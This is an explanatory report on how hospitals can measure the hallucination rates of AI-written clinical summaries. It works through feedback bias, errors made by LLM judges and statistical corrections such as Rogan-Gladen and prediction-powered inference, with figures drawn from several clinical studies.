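Users notice some errors much more easily than others. Suppose that of the hospital's 480 errors, 80 are striking, such as a drug that does not exist, and 400 are plausible, such as a dose from an old prescription. If users report half of the striking errors and 2% of the plausible ones, the hospital receives 40 + 8 = 48 reports. Dividing these by all 10,000 summaries gives an error rate of 0.48%, a tenth of the true rate. The hospital will also overestimate the share of errors that are striking, which is 83% among reported errors but 17% among all errors.

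If the hospital instead divided the 48 reports by the number of summaries that received any rating, the result would depend mostly on how often satisfied users leave ratings. The other 9,952 summaries look fine to their readers, although 432 of them contain an error.

| Share of summaries without a reported error that get a thumbs up | Summaries rated | Apparent hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
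| 1% | 148 | 32% |
| 10% | 1,043 | 4.6% |
| 20% | 2,038 | 2.4% |

The true rate is 4.8% in every row. The figure in the second row is close to that only by coincidence, and the hospital could not know that.

There is some evidence that public users often fail to notice errors. *Do No Harm* (2026) compared automatic hallucination scores for 1,000 popular medical chatbots with the reviews they had received, and found correlations close to zero (−0.04 to 0.07). This evidence is limited because the number of reviews, good or bad, rose almost exactly in line with the number of conversations, so it mainly reflected how much each chatbot was used. Automatic scores are also imprecise, which would push any correlation towards zero. The share of reviews that were negative would have been a better measure.

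Edits are another possible signal, and clinicians already make them. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) suggests monitoring how much users edit, how often they accept the text and how often they escalate a problem. But physicians also edit for style, and an unedited note may contain an error that nobody noticed. A panel of physicians reviewed 1,469 records from 16 clinics in Kenya, whether or not the clinicians had changed anything. According to *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, the panel found harmful recommendations from the model in 115 encounters, and 67 of those recommendations were still in the final documentation. A hospital that checked only edited notes could have missed many of these recommendations.

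### The Stanford pilot

A pilot at Stanford, published in May 2026, had much more feedback than these deployments but still left most outputs unrated. François Grolleau and colleagues built MedAgentBrief, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to draft the hospital-course part of discharge summaries. According to Stanford University's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* (2026), the 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit received new drafts by email every morning for ten weeks and could use or ignore them. The tool wrote 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges, and the physicians used its text in 57% of their final summaries.

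The main safety result was that 88% of unedited summaries had no potential for harm. Physicians reported omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. These percentages are based on the 100 summaries that the physicians rated, which were not a random sample.

| | Discharges | Rated | Share rated | Each rating stands for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician used the AI text | 219 | 88 | 40.2% | 2.5 discharges |
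| Physician did not use it | 165 | 12 | 7.3% | 13.75 discharges |
| Total | 384 | 100 | 26.0% | |

Physicians left 74% of discharges unrated, or 92% of drafts if each morning's version is counted separately. They were more than five times as likely to rate a summary if they had used it. A physician may ignore a draft because it is bad or because she has already written her own, so the unused drafts could be worse than the used ones or about as good.

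The weights in the last column allow a rough correction, assuming the physicians rated a random selection of the summaries within each row. The published results do not show which row the two summaries with hallucinations were in. The corrected hallucination rate is 1.3% if both were in the first row, 4.2% if there was one in each row, and 7.2% if both were in the second row. Similarly, the share of summaries with no potential for harm could be anything from 57% to 92%. The researchers could narrow these ranges considerably by publishing the results for used and unused summaries separately.

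The correction also relies on the ratings being accurate. The raters were the physicians using the tool, and some did not know the patients well. April Liang, a physician and one of the researchers, told Stanford University that the drafts helped most with complex patients who had been in hospital for a long time and whom she met shortly before discharge. With those patients, a physician is probably also least likely to notice a false statement about the first week in hospital.

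Much of the missing information had an innocent explanation. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), many omissions involved events after the overnight draft or laboratory results stored outside the clinical notes. The paper describes the omissions as "identifiable during physician review", in a passage quoted in TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing*. But any omission that a reviewing physician reports is identifiable, and the 25% excludes the omissions that physicians could not identify.

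One physician rated a summary as likely to cause moderate harm. The summary said that a patient had moved from intravenous to oral antibiotics, but left out that the course of treatment was already complete and that the oral antibiotics were a precaution for an unrelated condition. TechTarget reports that this rating triggered a review by two independent investigators, who decided that the summary posed no risk. They may well have been right, but reviewing only the summaries rated harmful can only lower the number counted as harmful. To find harms that had been missed, independent reviewers would also have needed to read some of the 88 summaries that physicians had rated as harmless and some of the 284 that nobody had rated.

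The pilot is fairly good evidence that physicians found the drafts useful and seldom saw anything dangerous in the ones they rated, but much weaker evidence that only 2% of the drafts contained a hallucination.

### Audits of suspect outputs

Hospitals can also overestimate the hallucination rate by checking the outputs most likely to be bad. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) suggests having language models flag potentially problematic cases for clinicians to review. This is a sensible way to find errors with limited staff. In the hypothetical hospital, physicians find an error in 30% of the flagged summaries they read and in only 2% of the unflagged ones. But reporting 30% as the product's hallucination rate would give a figure more than six times the true rate. OpenAI's tests on conversations that users had flagged have the same bias.

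The bias can grow if a hospital uses its audit results to improve the checker. In *AURA*, Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2026) developed a method for deciding which of a language model's judgments people should verify. They warn that if the initial labels come from the audited model, or from a small and biased set of human labels, the process may preserve and amplify the original bias. A hospital that trained its next checker only on confirmed errors from flagged summaries would have 300 examples of errors the current checker already catches and none of the 180 it misses.

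Griot and colleagues recommend randomly sampling conversations, alongside automatic detection of unsafe replies, because they do not expect voluntary ratings to be enough. A random sample also helps the hospital avoid mistaking a change in its checker for a change in the product that writes the summaries. Suppose the product stays the same, but a new checker catches 400 of the 480 errors instead of 300. If physicians read only flagged summaries, the reported rate rises from 3% to 4%, and the product appears worse. If they also read a random tenth of the unflagged summaries, they find about 8 errors there instead of 18, and the estimated rate stays at 4.8%.

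## What if the checker itself makes mistakes?

The last section's calculations assumed that physicians never make mistakes, but real physicians do. Most large studies also replace the physician with an LLM judge, a language model that labels another model's outputs, mainly to save time. Physicians in a University of Wisconsin study took about 10 minutes to review each AI-written summary, while a language model took seconds, according to WisBusiness' *UW Health* (2026). At 10 minutes each, one physician would need most of a working year to review 10,000 summaries.

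### How false alarms inflate a low rate

Suppose a product writes 10,000 sentences and 100 of them, or 1%, contain a hallucination. A judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97% would label them like this:

| | Hallucination | No hallucination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 297 | 387 |
| Unflagged | 10 | 9,603 | 9,613 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The judge flags 3.9% of cases as hallucinations, almost four times the true rate, and fewer than a quarter of those flags are correct (90 of 387). As with the infection test, this happens because cases without hallucinations far outnumber cases with them.

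Even a product that never hallucinated would get a rate of 3% from this judge. If an update halved the true rate to 0.5%, the reported rate would fall only from 3.9% to 3.4%, and a hospital might conclude that the update had barely helped.

The bias changes direction when errors are common. At a true rate of about 23%, this judge's missed errors and false alarms would cancel out. Above that, the reported rate would be too low, for example 46.5% when the true rate was 50%. With the same judge, a product's reported rate could therefore be too high on routine notes and too low on a set of trick questions, where errors are more common.

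A hospital could easily overlook the problem if it looked only at how often the judge is right. This judge labels 96.9% of the sentences correctly, but a judge that never flagged anything would be right about 99% of them.

### The Rogan-Gladen correction

In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a way to work back from the share of people who test positive to the share who have the disease. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to LLM judges. The flagged sentences are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

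flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

flagged rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the judge above, this is (0.0387 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), or 0.0087 / 0.87, which is 1%.

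Statisticians call the denominator Youden's J. It is the share of sentences with errors that the judge flags minus the share of sentences without errors that it flags, here 90% minus 3%, or 0.87. If the two shares are equal, J is 0 and the flags contain no information about which sentences have errors. If J is 0.1, the formula multiplies any mistake in the flagged rate about tenfold.

Even a good judge can produce misleading results when errors are rare, because most of its flags are then false alarms. If the hospital wrongly believes the judge's specificity is 98%, it will calculate a true error rate of 2.1%. If it believes the specificity is 96%, it will get −0.15%, which is impossible. Lee and colleagues replace negative results with zero.

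The hospital has to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, which contains outputs labelled by both humans and the judge. Lee and colleagues derive a confidence interval that allows for the limited size of this set. They simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%, using 1,000 outputs and a calibration set of 200. (They count a correct answer as positive, so their sensitivity is this report's specificity, and vice versa.) The usual interval around the judge's raw rate almost never contained the true rate, while the corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

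Lee and colleagues also give a rule for choosing which outputs humans should label. For the judge in the table, humans would label about 14 clean sentences for every sentence with an error. The ratio is this high because, when errors are rare, the estimate depends mainly on how often the judge wrongly flags clean sentences.

The physicians could also ignore the judge and estimate the rate directly by labeling a random sample themselves, which is often more precise for the same number of human labels. Lee and colleagues' formula implies that a judge with 95% sensitivity and specificity is worth using with this correction only if the true rate is between about 6% and 94%. At a true rate of 1%, the judge's sensitivity and specificity would both have to be slightly above 99%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, where users pick the better of two answers, and none was accurate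 enough to beat human labels alone. Claude Opus 4.6 came close, and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the judge's rate without estimating its sensitivity or specificity. Physicians label a random sample of the outputs. The hospital subtracts the physicians' rate from the judge's rate on that sample, then subtracts the difference from the judge's rate on all the outputs. For example, if physicians find errors in 10 of 1,000 sentences and the judge flags 39 of the same sentences, the judge's rate is 2.9 percentage points too high. Subtracting 2.9 points from the judge's rate of 3.87% on all the outputs gives about 1%.

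A refined version, PPI++, also decides how much weight to give the judge:

true rate = physicians' rate on the sample + weight × (judge's rate on the other outputs − judge's rate on the sample)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's ratings. PPI++ uses the weight that makes the estimate most precise. For the judge above, that weight is about 0.23, close to the share of its flags that are real. If a judge is useless, the weight falls to about 0 and the hospital gets its physicians' own result. In that case, the Rogan-Gladen formula would divide by a number close to 0.

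*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that PPI is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. The table applies the paper's formulas to the same judge, assuming that physicians label 1,000 random sentences and the judge labels a practically unlimited number.

| Method | 95% margin of error, true rate 1% | 95% margin of error, true rate 10% |
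|---|---|---|
| Physicians' labels alone | ±0.62 points | ±1.86 points |
| Rogan-Gladen | ±1.23 points | ±1.34 points |
| PPI | ±1.07 points | ±1.19 points |
| PPI++ | ±0.55 points | ±1.09 points |

At a true rate of 10%, all three corrections do better than the physicians' labels alone. At 1%, only PPI++ does, and physicians could match its gain by reading another 250 sentences.

When there are few human labels, another option is to assume the judge's error rates fall within a plausible range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates that range from the labelled outputs. Using a range can introduce some bias but reduces the influence of chance. The method lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the simpler methods, and a version that grouped outputs by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%.

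### Do a judge's error rates carry over?

Labels are expensive, so a hospital may want to reuse a vendor's calibration set. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works if the true rate differs between the two, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity do not. Suppose the vendor calibrated the judge on notes with errors in 5% of sentences, and the hospital's true rate is 1%. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97% in both places, the methods would give these estimates for the hospital:

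| Method | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.0% |
| PPI | 1.5% |
| Begg and Greenes | 2.9% |

The Begg and Greenes method does worst because it assumes that the share of flags that are real is the same in the vendor's notes and the hospital's. That share is 61% in the vendor's notes but 23% in the hospital's.

The advantage disappears if the judge's error rates change. Suppose the hospital's notes are full of local abbreviations that confuse the judge, and its specificity drops to 94%. The judge now flags 6.8% of sentences, and the Rogan-Gladen formula, still using a specificity of 97%, gives a hallucination rate of 4.4%.

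Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether judges' error rates stay the same when the model they are judging changes. Two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered multiple-choice questions from a benchmark called MMLU-Pro. Two larger models then read each answer's reasoning, without the final choice, and judged whether it led to the correct option. Here are the results for one judge, Mistral Large, on the biology questions, converted so that "positive" means an error:

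| | Gemma 3's answers | Qwen 2.5's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's sensitivity | 34.8% | 39.5% |
| Judge's specificity | 74.6% | 98.8% |
| Youden's J | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| **True error rate** | **23.4%** | **28.2%** |
| Judge's raw rate | 30.1% | 17.4% |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on Qwen 2.5 only | 75.6% | 42.3% |
| Rogan-Gladen, calibrated on each model | 42.5% | 42.3% |
| PPI++, calibrated on each model | 19.4% | 33.5% |

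The judge missed most errors by both models. It also wrongly flagged a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers, but only about 1% of Qwen 2.5's. This is an example of the spectrum effect, because the judge's accuracy depends on which model's answers it is checking.

The raw rates made Gemma 3 look worse than Qwen 2.5 when it was actually better, and reusing Qwen 2.5's calibration made this error much larger. Calibrating on each model separately did not make the Rogan-Gladen correction useful, because J was so low for Gemma 3 that the confidence interval ran from 0% to 100%. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but exaggerated the gap between them.

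The problem was worst in biology, where J differed clearly between the two models for both judges. In mathematics, law and engineering, the confidence intervals for the difference included zero. In law, though, Mistral Large missed so many errors that it flagged only 28% of Gemma 3's answers when 67% were wrong. The tests may exaggerate how bad judges are, because a model can reach the right option through faulty reasoning, and a judge that correctly rejects that reasoning is counted as raising a false alarm.

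Lee and colleagues agree with Fiedler on the algebra, and their results are compatible. The Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid when the true hallucination rate changes, as long as the judge's error rates stay fixed, but Fiedler shows that a new model can change those error rates a great deal. A hospital would have to label some of its own outputs to find out whether a borrowed calibration still applies. If it labels a random sample, it can use PPI++ instead of the borrowed calibration.

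### Epic's summaries in seven hospitals

Bodanki, Capone and colleagues evaluated Epic's AI summaries of inpatient records across a seven-hospital health system, in a preprint posted on medRxiv in August 2026. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) reports the main results. The tool wrote 706 summaries for 445 hospital encounters, using an average of 5.8% of the available notes. Yesil Science calls this cherry-picking, but Epic may not intend the tool to cover the whole chart, since Epic's *AI for Clinicians* describes it as highlighting important updates from recent patient data.

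The researchers built an automated detector that splits each summary into small factual units and looks for hallucinations. They developed it on 30 summaries, compared it with physicians' decisions on 5 more, and ran it on the other 671. It flagged 11.79% of 40,452 units, about seven per summary. Yesil Science concludes that nearly one in eight facts was fabricated, but that would be true only if the detector wrongly flagged about as many units as it missed.

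The detector agreed with the physicians on 96.95% of the 295 units in the five validation summaries and disagreed on nine. If the same proportion held in the other summaries, the true rate could be anywhere from 8.7%, if all the disagreements were false alarms, to 14.8%, if all were missed errors.

These limits are uncertain because the validation set is small. Even if the units were independent, the disagreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6% to 5.7%, and units from the same summary probably aren't independent. The table shows what two possible detectors would imply, using illustrative values for sensitivity and specificity that do not come from the study.

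| Sensitivity | Specificity | True rate if 11.79% of units are flagged | Agreement with physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95% | 8.0% | 94.6% |
| 70% | 97% | 13.1% | 93.5% |

The two detectors agree with physicians at similar rates, but one implies a true rate more than 60% higher than the other. Both agreement figures are somewhat lower than the measured 96.95%, but five summaries are too few to rule them out. It would help to know how many of the nine disagreements were false alarms and how many were missed errors, although the validation set probably contained only about 35 errors from which to estimate sensitivity.

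Physicians also have to label the exact text that the detector graded. When the tool regenerated summaries, only 37.9% of 385 pairs had the same meaning, so a new summary of the same chart could contain different errors.

### When physicians disagree

All these corrections treat the human labels as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that the humans either agree or have a rule for settling disagreements. If physicians miss a fifth of real errors and raise no false alarms, a true rate of 1% will be measured as 0.8%, no matter how many outputs they label.

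HLTH (2026) describes VeriFact, a Stanford system that checks each statement in AI-written text against the patient's record. Clinicians labelled statements from hospital-course summaries as supported or unsupported by the record. The highest agreement between clinicians was 88.5%, so even those who agreed most often differed on more than one statement in ten, about the same share as the Epic detector flagged.

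VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' combined and adjudicated labels up to 92.7% of the time. This figure is not directly comparable with how often clinicians agreed with each other, so it may not mean that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. If two clinicians were each right about 94% of statements and made their mistakes independently, they would agree with each other only 88.7% of the time, even though each would be slightly more accurate than a system that was right 92.7% of the time. A fairer test would compare each clinician's labels with adjudicated labels that the clinician had no part in.

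Clinicians can disagree even more when they give an overall score. In *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, 15 surgeons rated AI-written summaries. Their agreement was moderate, but the confidence intervals for most of the qualities they scored extended into the poor-to-fair range. One type of apparent error accounted for most of the low correctness scores. Of the 150 correctness ratings, 35 were one of the two lowest scores, and 26 of those 35 came from cases where surgeons initially thought the postoperative date was wrong.

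*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) argues that overall ratings are too subjective to show developers which facts a model gets wrong. Checking individual facts against the record is more objective, but the paper points out that the record itself can be unreliable.

In November 2026, UW Health in Wisconsin announced the release of an LLM judge for AI-written summaries through Epic's open-source repository. The judge scores each summary on nine items, including accuracy, completeness, organization and clarity, and flags those that fall short. Any health system can use it for free. WisBusiness reports that the best version agreed with physicians about as closely as physicians agreed with each other.

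This result is encouraging for screening summaries, but the score is not a hallucination rate. Equal agreement also does not mean that the judge makes the same kinds of mistakes as a physician. If several physicians make random mistakes in both directions, these will partly cancel out when a hospital averages thousands of scores, but averaging will not correct for a judge that is consistently slightly too lenient. Epic also helped build and test the judge, which hospitals will use on Epic's own summaries. Hospitals can, however, test the public version on a sample that their physicians have labelled.

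### Different standards for different outputs

A judge that follows its instructions perfectly can still give a misleading hallucination rate if those instructions define errors badly. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (Chiranthan, 2026) evaluated AI-written visit notes under two standards. When the evaluation counted anything not explicitly in the transcript as a hallucination, the average rate was 35%. When it allowed valid clinical inferences, such as replacing a patient's everyday words with a medical term, the rate fell to 9%.

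The more generous standard also accepts care plans that are consistent with guidelines, so a note could pass even if it records sensible advice that the clinician never gave. The patient would leave without the advice, and the next doctor would assume the patient had received it.

Literal checking can also penalize people for explaining things. *Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* reports a hallucination rate of 40.6% for plain-language summaries by human experts and 9.6% for scientific summaries by AI. The summaries came from different datasets, so the two rates are not a fair comparison of experts and AI. But the paper suggests that the checker flagged context experts had added to help lay readers.

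Using both standards in one study creates what diagnostic researchers call differential verification, in which different patients get different reference standards. The elbow study in the last section had this problem because some patients got an X-ray and others got a telephone call. Suppose a literal judge flags 3,500 of 10,000 sentences, and physicians dismiss 2,600 of them as valid inferences. The hospital reports a rate of 9%. As in the Stanford pilot, this kind of review can only lower the count, because nobody with medical training has read the other 6,500 sentences. Some of those may repeat the patient's words accurately and still be misleading. If a patient calls a panic attack a "heart attack" and the note lists a previous heart attack, the literal judge will accept it.

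### Shared blind spots

An LLM judge may miss an error because it would have made the same one. If the judge and the model that wrote a summary both learned an outdated maximum dose, the judge may approve that dose when it appears in the summary. This is a bigger risk for factual errors than for unfaithful statements, because a judge given the chart can compare it with the summary without relying on its own medical knowledge. But the judge may still misread an ambiguous abbreviation the same way the summarizing model did.

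Adding a second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes. Two judges that each miss 10% of errors will together miss only 1% if their mistakes are independent. If they miss the same errors, they will still miss 10% together, and their agreement will make the result look more reliable than it is.

It can be hard to tell whether a judge shares a model's blind spots. In Fiedler's biology tests, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a J of 0.18 on answers from Gemma 3, an older model in the same family, and 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5. Shared blind spots could explain the lower score, but Mistral Large, from a different company, was also much worse at judging Gemma 3, so something about Gemma 3's answers probably made them hard for both judges.

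If the checker misses certain kinds of errors, comparing its results with physicians' labels on real outputs would show that its sensitivity is low. Testing it on errors that researchers invented might not reveal the problem, because those errors did not come from the model being tested and may not include the kinds the checker misses.

### Physicians who have already seen an answer

Physicians' labels are a less useful reference standard if an AI draft has influenced them. Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes a pilot of an Epic tool on 100 general medicine admissions. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI-written hospital-course summaries than of the physician-written ones, but attending physicians who reviewed the notes found more inaccuracies in those that started as AI drafts. A hospital that used the residents' edits as its reference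 standard would have concluded that the AI summaries were better.

Showing physicians the judge's flags can cause a similar problem. Suppose 300 sentences contain 12 errors, and a judge flags 9 of them and 9 correct sentences. Physicians who label the sentences without seeing the flags find all 12 errors. A second group sees the flags first, labels 4 of the flagged correct sentences as errors, and overlooks the 3 errors that the judge missed.

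| | Physicians who did not see the flags | Physicians who saw the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Errors found | 12 (4.0%) | 13 (4.3%) |
| Agreement with the judge | 96.0% | 98.3% |
| Judge's apparent sensitivity | 75% | 100% |
| Judge's apparent specificity | 96.9% | 98.3% |

The two groups report almost the same hallucination rate, but the second group's labels make the judge appear to catch every error when it misses a quarter of them.

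## Do clinicians catch the errors before they matter?

A common reply to worries about hallucination is that a clinician reviews every draft before signing it. If clinicians caught everything, the rate in raw drafts would matter only because corrections take time. To find out how much they catch, a hospital has to separate three quantities: the errors a model generates, the errors that survive review and remain in the signed text, and the errors that harm a patient. Most published rates count only the errors generated. The number that survive is:

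surviving errors = sum over error types of (number generated × share missed)

The share of errors that a clinician misses when checking the output is one minus the clinician's sensitivity. Each type of error needs its own miss rate, because a clinician may spot one type easily and overlook another.

### A trial in a paediatric emergency department

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026), a medRxiv preprint from October 2026, gives figures for both parts of the formula. The researchers randomly assigned 153 children leaving a paediatric emergency department to two groups. For one group, clinicians put together the discharge documents from standard templates. For the other, they reviewed drafts by an open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers. The analysis covered 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts.

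None of the 117 final records for physicians contained a discrepancy rated as seriously consequential. But many smaller errors got through in the AI group:

| Type of error | Generated | Corrected | Surviving | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 4 | 18% |
| Wrong expansion of an abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 16 | 73% |
| Total | 44 | 24 | 20 | 45% |

The model made as many unsupported additions as wrong expansions, but the signed records contained four times as many wrong expansions as unsupported additions. The counts are small, and the 95% confidence intervals for the share missed are roughly 7% to 39% for additions and 52% to 87% for expansions. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

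A clinician who has just examined a child will probably notice a symptom that nobody mentioned. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to see because it replaces something true. "BS normal" can mean normal breath sounds or normal bowel sounds, and either would look natural in a child's record. Some clinicians may also have noticed a wrong expansion but left it because it made no difference to the child's care. The trial counted corrections, so we can't tell whether clinicians missed the remaining errors or ignored them.

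Suppose the vendor offers a choice of two updates, one that eliminates unsupported additions and one that eliminates wrong expansions. Either would halve the errors generated, from 44 to 22, so they would score the same on a benchmark. But the first would reduce surviving errors from 20 to 16, while the second would reduce them to 4.

The overall share of errors that clinicians correct also depends on the mix of errors. These clinicians corrected 55% of the errors in the table. If the model had made nine unsupported additions for every wrong expansion, the same clinicians would have corrected about 76%. With the ratio reversed, they would have corrected about 33%. A hospital therefore cannot apply the 55% figure from this trial to a different product, whose mix of errors may differ.

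### From surviving errors to harm

Estimating harm requires multiplying each term in the formula by the chance that a surviving error of that type harms a patient, which can reverse the order again. If 1 in 50 surviving additions harmed a patient but only 1 in 1,000 surviving expansions did, the 4 additions would be expected to cause five times as much harm as the 16 expansions.

There were no seriously consequential discrepancies in the trial, which is reassuring, but 58 AI-assisted records are too few to rule out rare ones. If 1% of such records contained one, there would still be a 56% chance of finding none in 58. The trial also did not measure long-term health outcomes. Its main outcome was whether families' understanding at follow-up matched the record, and the two groups were almost identical (difference −0.01, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.10). A family that believed a mistake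 in the record would presumably still count as having understood it.

Other studies also rely on ratings of potential harm, including the San Francisco study of emergency summaries by Kornblith and colleagues. The ratings in that study were low. Kornblith and colleagues found that hallucinations and inaccuracies were most common in the plan section, while omissions were concentrated in the history and physical examination. A clinician could use this to decide which sections to check most carefully, although omissions are hard to find by reading the draft alone.

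Reviewers do not always stop dangerous errors. In the Kenyan clinics described earlier, 58% of the model's harmful recommendations remained in the final documentation, compared with 45% of errors in the paediatric trial. Harmful advice in the documentation does not necessarily mean that a patient was harmed.

### Residents' edits at NYU Langone

The earlier account of NYU Langone's pilot showed why residents' edits make a poor reference standard. The full paper, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025), gives more detail on what the residents changed and what they left in.

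The team randomly selected 100 general medicine admissions of four to eight days. Each admission had two summaries, one by the patient's own clinicians and one by Epic's tool, which used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten residents had 10 minutes to read a patient's record and 3 minutes to improve each summary, without being told its source. Eight attending physicians then compared the edited versions, also without being told the source.

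| | AI-written | Physician-written |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of text edited | 31.5% | 44.8% |
| Average characters added | 197 | 359 |
| Average characters removed | 396 | 422 |
| Ratings that found this version freer of false statements after editing | 19 of 200 | 52 of 200 |

In the other 129 ratings, the attending physicians saw no difference in false statements. When they preferred the physician-written version on this point, the difference was usually slight (43 of 52 ratings). They rated the AI-written summaries as more complete, and the overall quality scores did not differ significantly.

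The table suggests that residents edited the AI drafts less mostly because the physician-written summaries were shorter and less complete to begin with, rather than because they trusted the AI too much. They removed about as much text from both kinds of summary but added much more to the physician-written ones. Residents who spot a false statement would usually remove or replace it, so the lower overall percentage of editing in the AI drafts is weak evidence of how hard they looked for errors.

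The edited AI drafts may also have contained more false statements because they started with more, rather than because of the residents' attitude to them. For example, if the AI drafts started with 60 false statements and the physician-written drafts with 20, residents who removed half from each group would leave 30 and 10, despite being equally careful with both. Small and colleagues did not report how many false statements the drafts contained before editing, so the share the residents missed is unknown.

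Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output and overlook its mistakes. Small and colleagues list it as one possible cause, alongside the prompt, how the software processed the notes, the model's training data and the study design. The residents did not officially know which summaries were AI-written, though they may have recognized the style. The attending physicians attributed many of the errors to awkward language or events in the wrong order. The tool was prone to these problems because its models accepted only short inputs, so it had to work from summaries of summaries. Newer models can read much more text at once.

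In a commentary on the study, *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, Subramanian and Rosner (2025) point out that the residents were reviewing unfamiliar patients and may not have had enough time to detect subtle errors. A doctor who had cared for the patient all week would know more but might have less than 13 minutes for the review.

NYU Langone has since added links from each fact in a draft to the note it came from. The links should make it quicker to check a suspicious statement, but only if the clinician clicks on them, and they can't show what the draft left out.

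### Does approval show that a summary is accurate?

Researchers at Imperial College London asked doctors whether they would sign AI-written discharge summaries. Their study, published in *JAMA Network Open* in November 2026, covered 1,294 stays at five London hospitals. GPT-4o mini wrote the summaries for 645 stays, and clinicians had written those for the other 649. Imperial College London's *Could AI improve discharge summaries* reports that 12 doctors who routinely write such summaries assessed them without knowing which were AI-written. The doctors approved 92% of the AI summaries with only minor changes, compared with 70% of the clinicians' summaries.

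The doctors also scored each summary for potential harm from missing or incorrect information. *AI discharge summaries outperform doctors in London trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that 26.2% of the AI summaries scored 3 or higher for the section describing the hospital stay, compared with 45.1% of the clinicians' summaries. For the section on plans and requested actions, 26.8% of the AI summaries and 51.5% of the clinicians' scored 3 or higher.

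These results favour the AI, but they also show that approval is poor evidence of accuracy. The doctors declined to approve only 8% of the AI summaries, but 26.2% had a harm score of 3 or more, so the doctors must have approved at least 18% that scored that high. The same calculation gives at least 15% for the clinicians' summaries. A doctor may have approved a summary because the problem seemed to need only a minor change, but a minor change can fix a dangerous error, such as deleting one character to correct a dose from 50 mg to 5 mg.

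The team's earlier pilot shows the same gap on a much smaller scale. In *Real-World Implementation of Large Language Models for Writing Clinical Discharge Summaries*, Goldsmith and colleagues (2026) asked doctors whether they would sign their name to each summary. For the nine summaries in the final test, the doctors answered "yes" to three, "yes, with minor changes" to five and "no" to one. They rated the clinical summary as accurate in only seven cases, so they must have been willing to sign at least one that they considered inaccurate, perhaps after a correction.

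Approval rates also depend on which answers the form allows. In the first round of the pilot, doctors could answer only "yes" or "no", and they rejected 47% of the summaries. The team then improved the prompt and added "yes, with minor changes" as an answer. Rejections fell to 18%, but the share of plain "yes" answers barely changed, from 53% to 54%. The better prompt may have helped, but the new option could account for most of the fall.

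Approval rates are more useful for comparing two sets of summaries than for estimating how many contain errors. The same doctors judged both sets in the London study, so a lenient doctor would raise both rates. Good writing may still have influenced the doctors, since the AI summaries also scored higher for tone and clarity, and a reader may trust a clear summary more.

In routine use, a signature is even weaker evidence, because a doctor can sign without checking the record. An edit at least shows that somebody read part of the draft, but its size doesn't reflect its clinical importance. Removing "no" from "no chest pain" reverses the meaning by deleting three characters, while rewriting a paragraph in the doctor's preferred style changes hundreds. A hospital that ranks clinicians by how much they edit could easily reward those who make the most stylistic changes. In the paediatric trial,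 clinicians edited 83% of the AI drafts and still missed 45% of the errors in the table above. To measure the share missed, a hospital needs someone to list the errors in the raw draft and then check which remain in the signed version.

### Compared with what?

Clinicians also make mistakes when they write without AI, so a hospital needs to know whether signed notes contain more errors with the AI than without it. Suppose 6% of the notes clinicians write themselves contain an error, 10% of AI drafts do, and review adds no new errors. If clinicians correct half of the faulty drafts, 5% of signed notes will contain an error, which is lower than the rate without AI. If they correct only a quarter, 7.5% will. The rates with and without AI are equal when clinicians correct 40% of the faulty drafts, which leaves errors in 6% of signed notes.

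The London result therefore depends heavily on how good the clinicians' summaries were. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated and physician-written discharge summaries*, a Dutch study from April 2025, found the opposite preference. Eight clinicians assessed 292 pairs of summaries without knowing which were written by AI. Both reviewers trusted the physician-written summary in 95.5% of cases and the AI-written one in 85.3%. The AI results are fairly similar in the two studies (92% in London and 85.3% in the Dutch study), but the clinician results are far apart (70% and 95.5%). Some of that gap may come from the wording, since the studies asked different questions. Still, a product could plausibly write better summaries than the clinicians at one hospital and worse ones than those at another.

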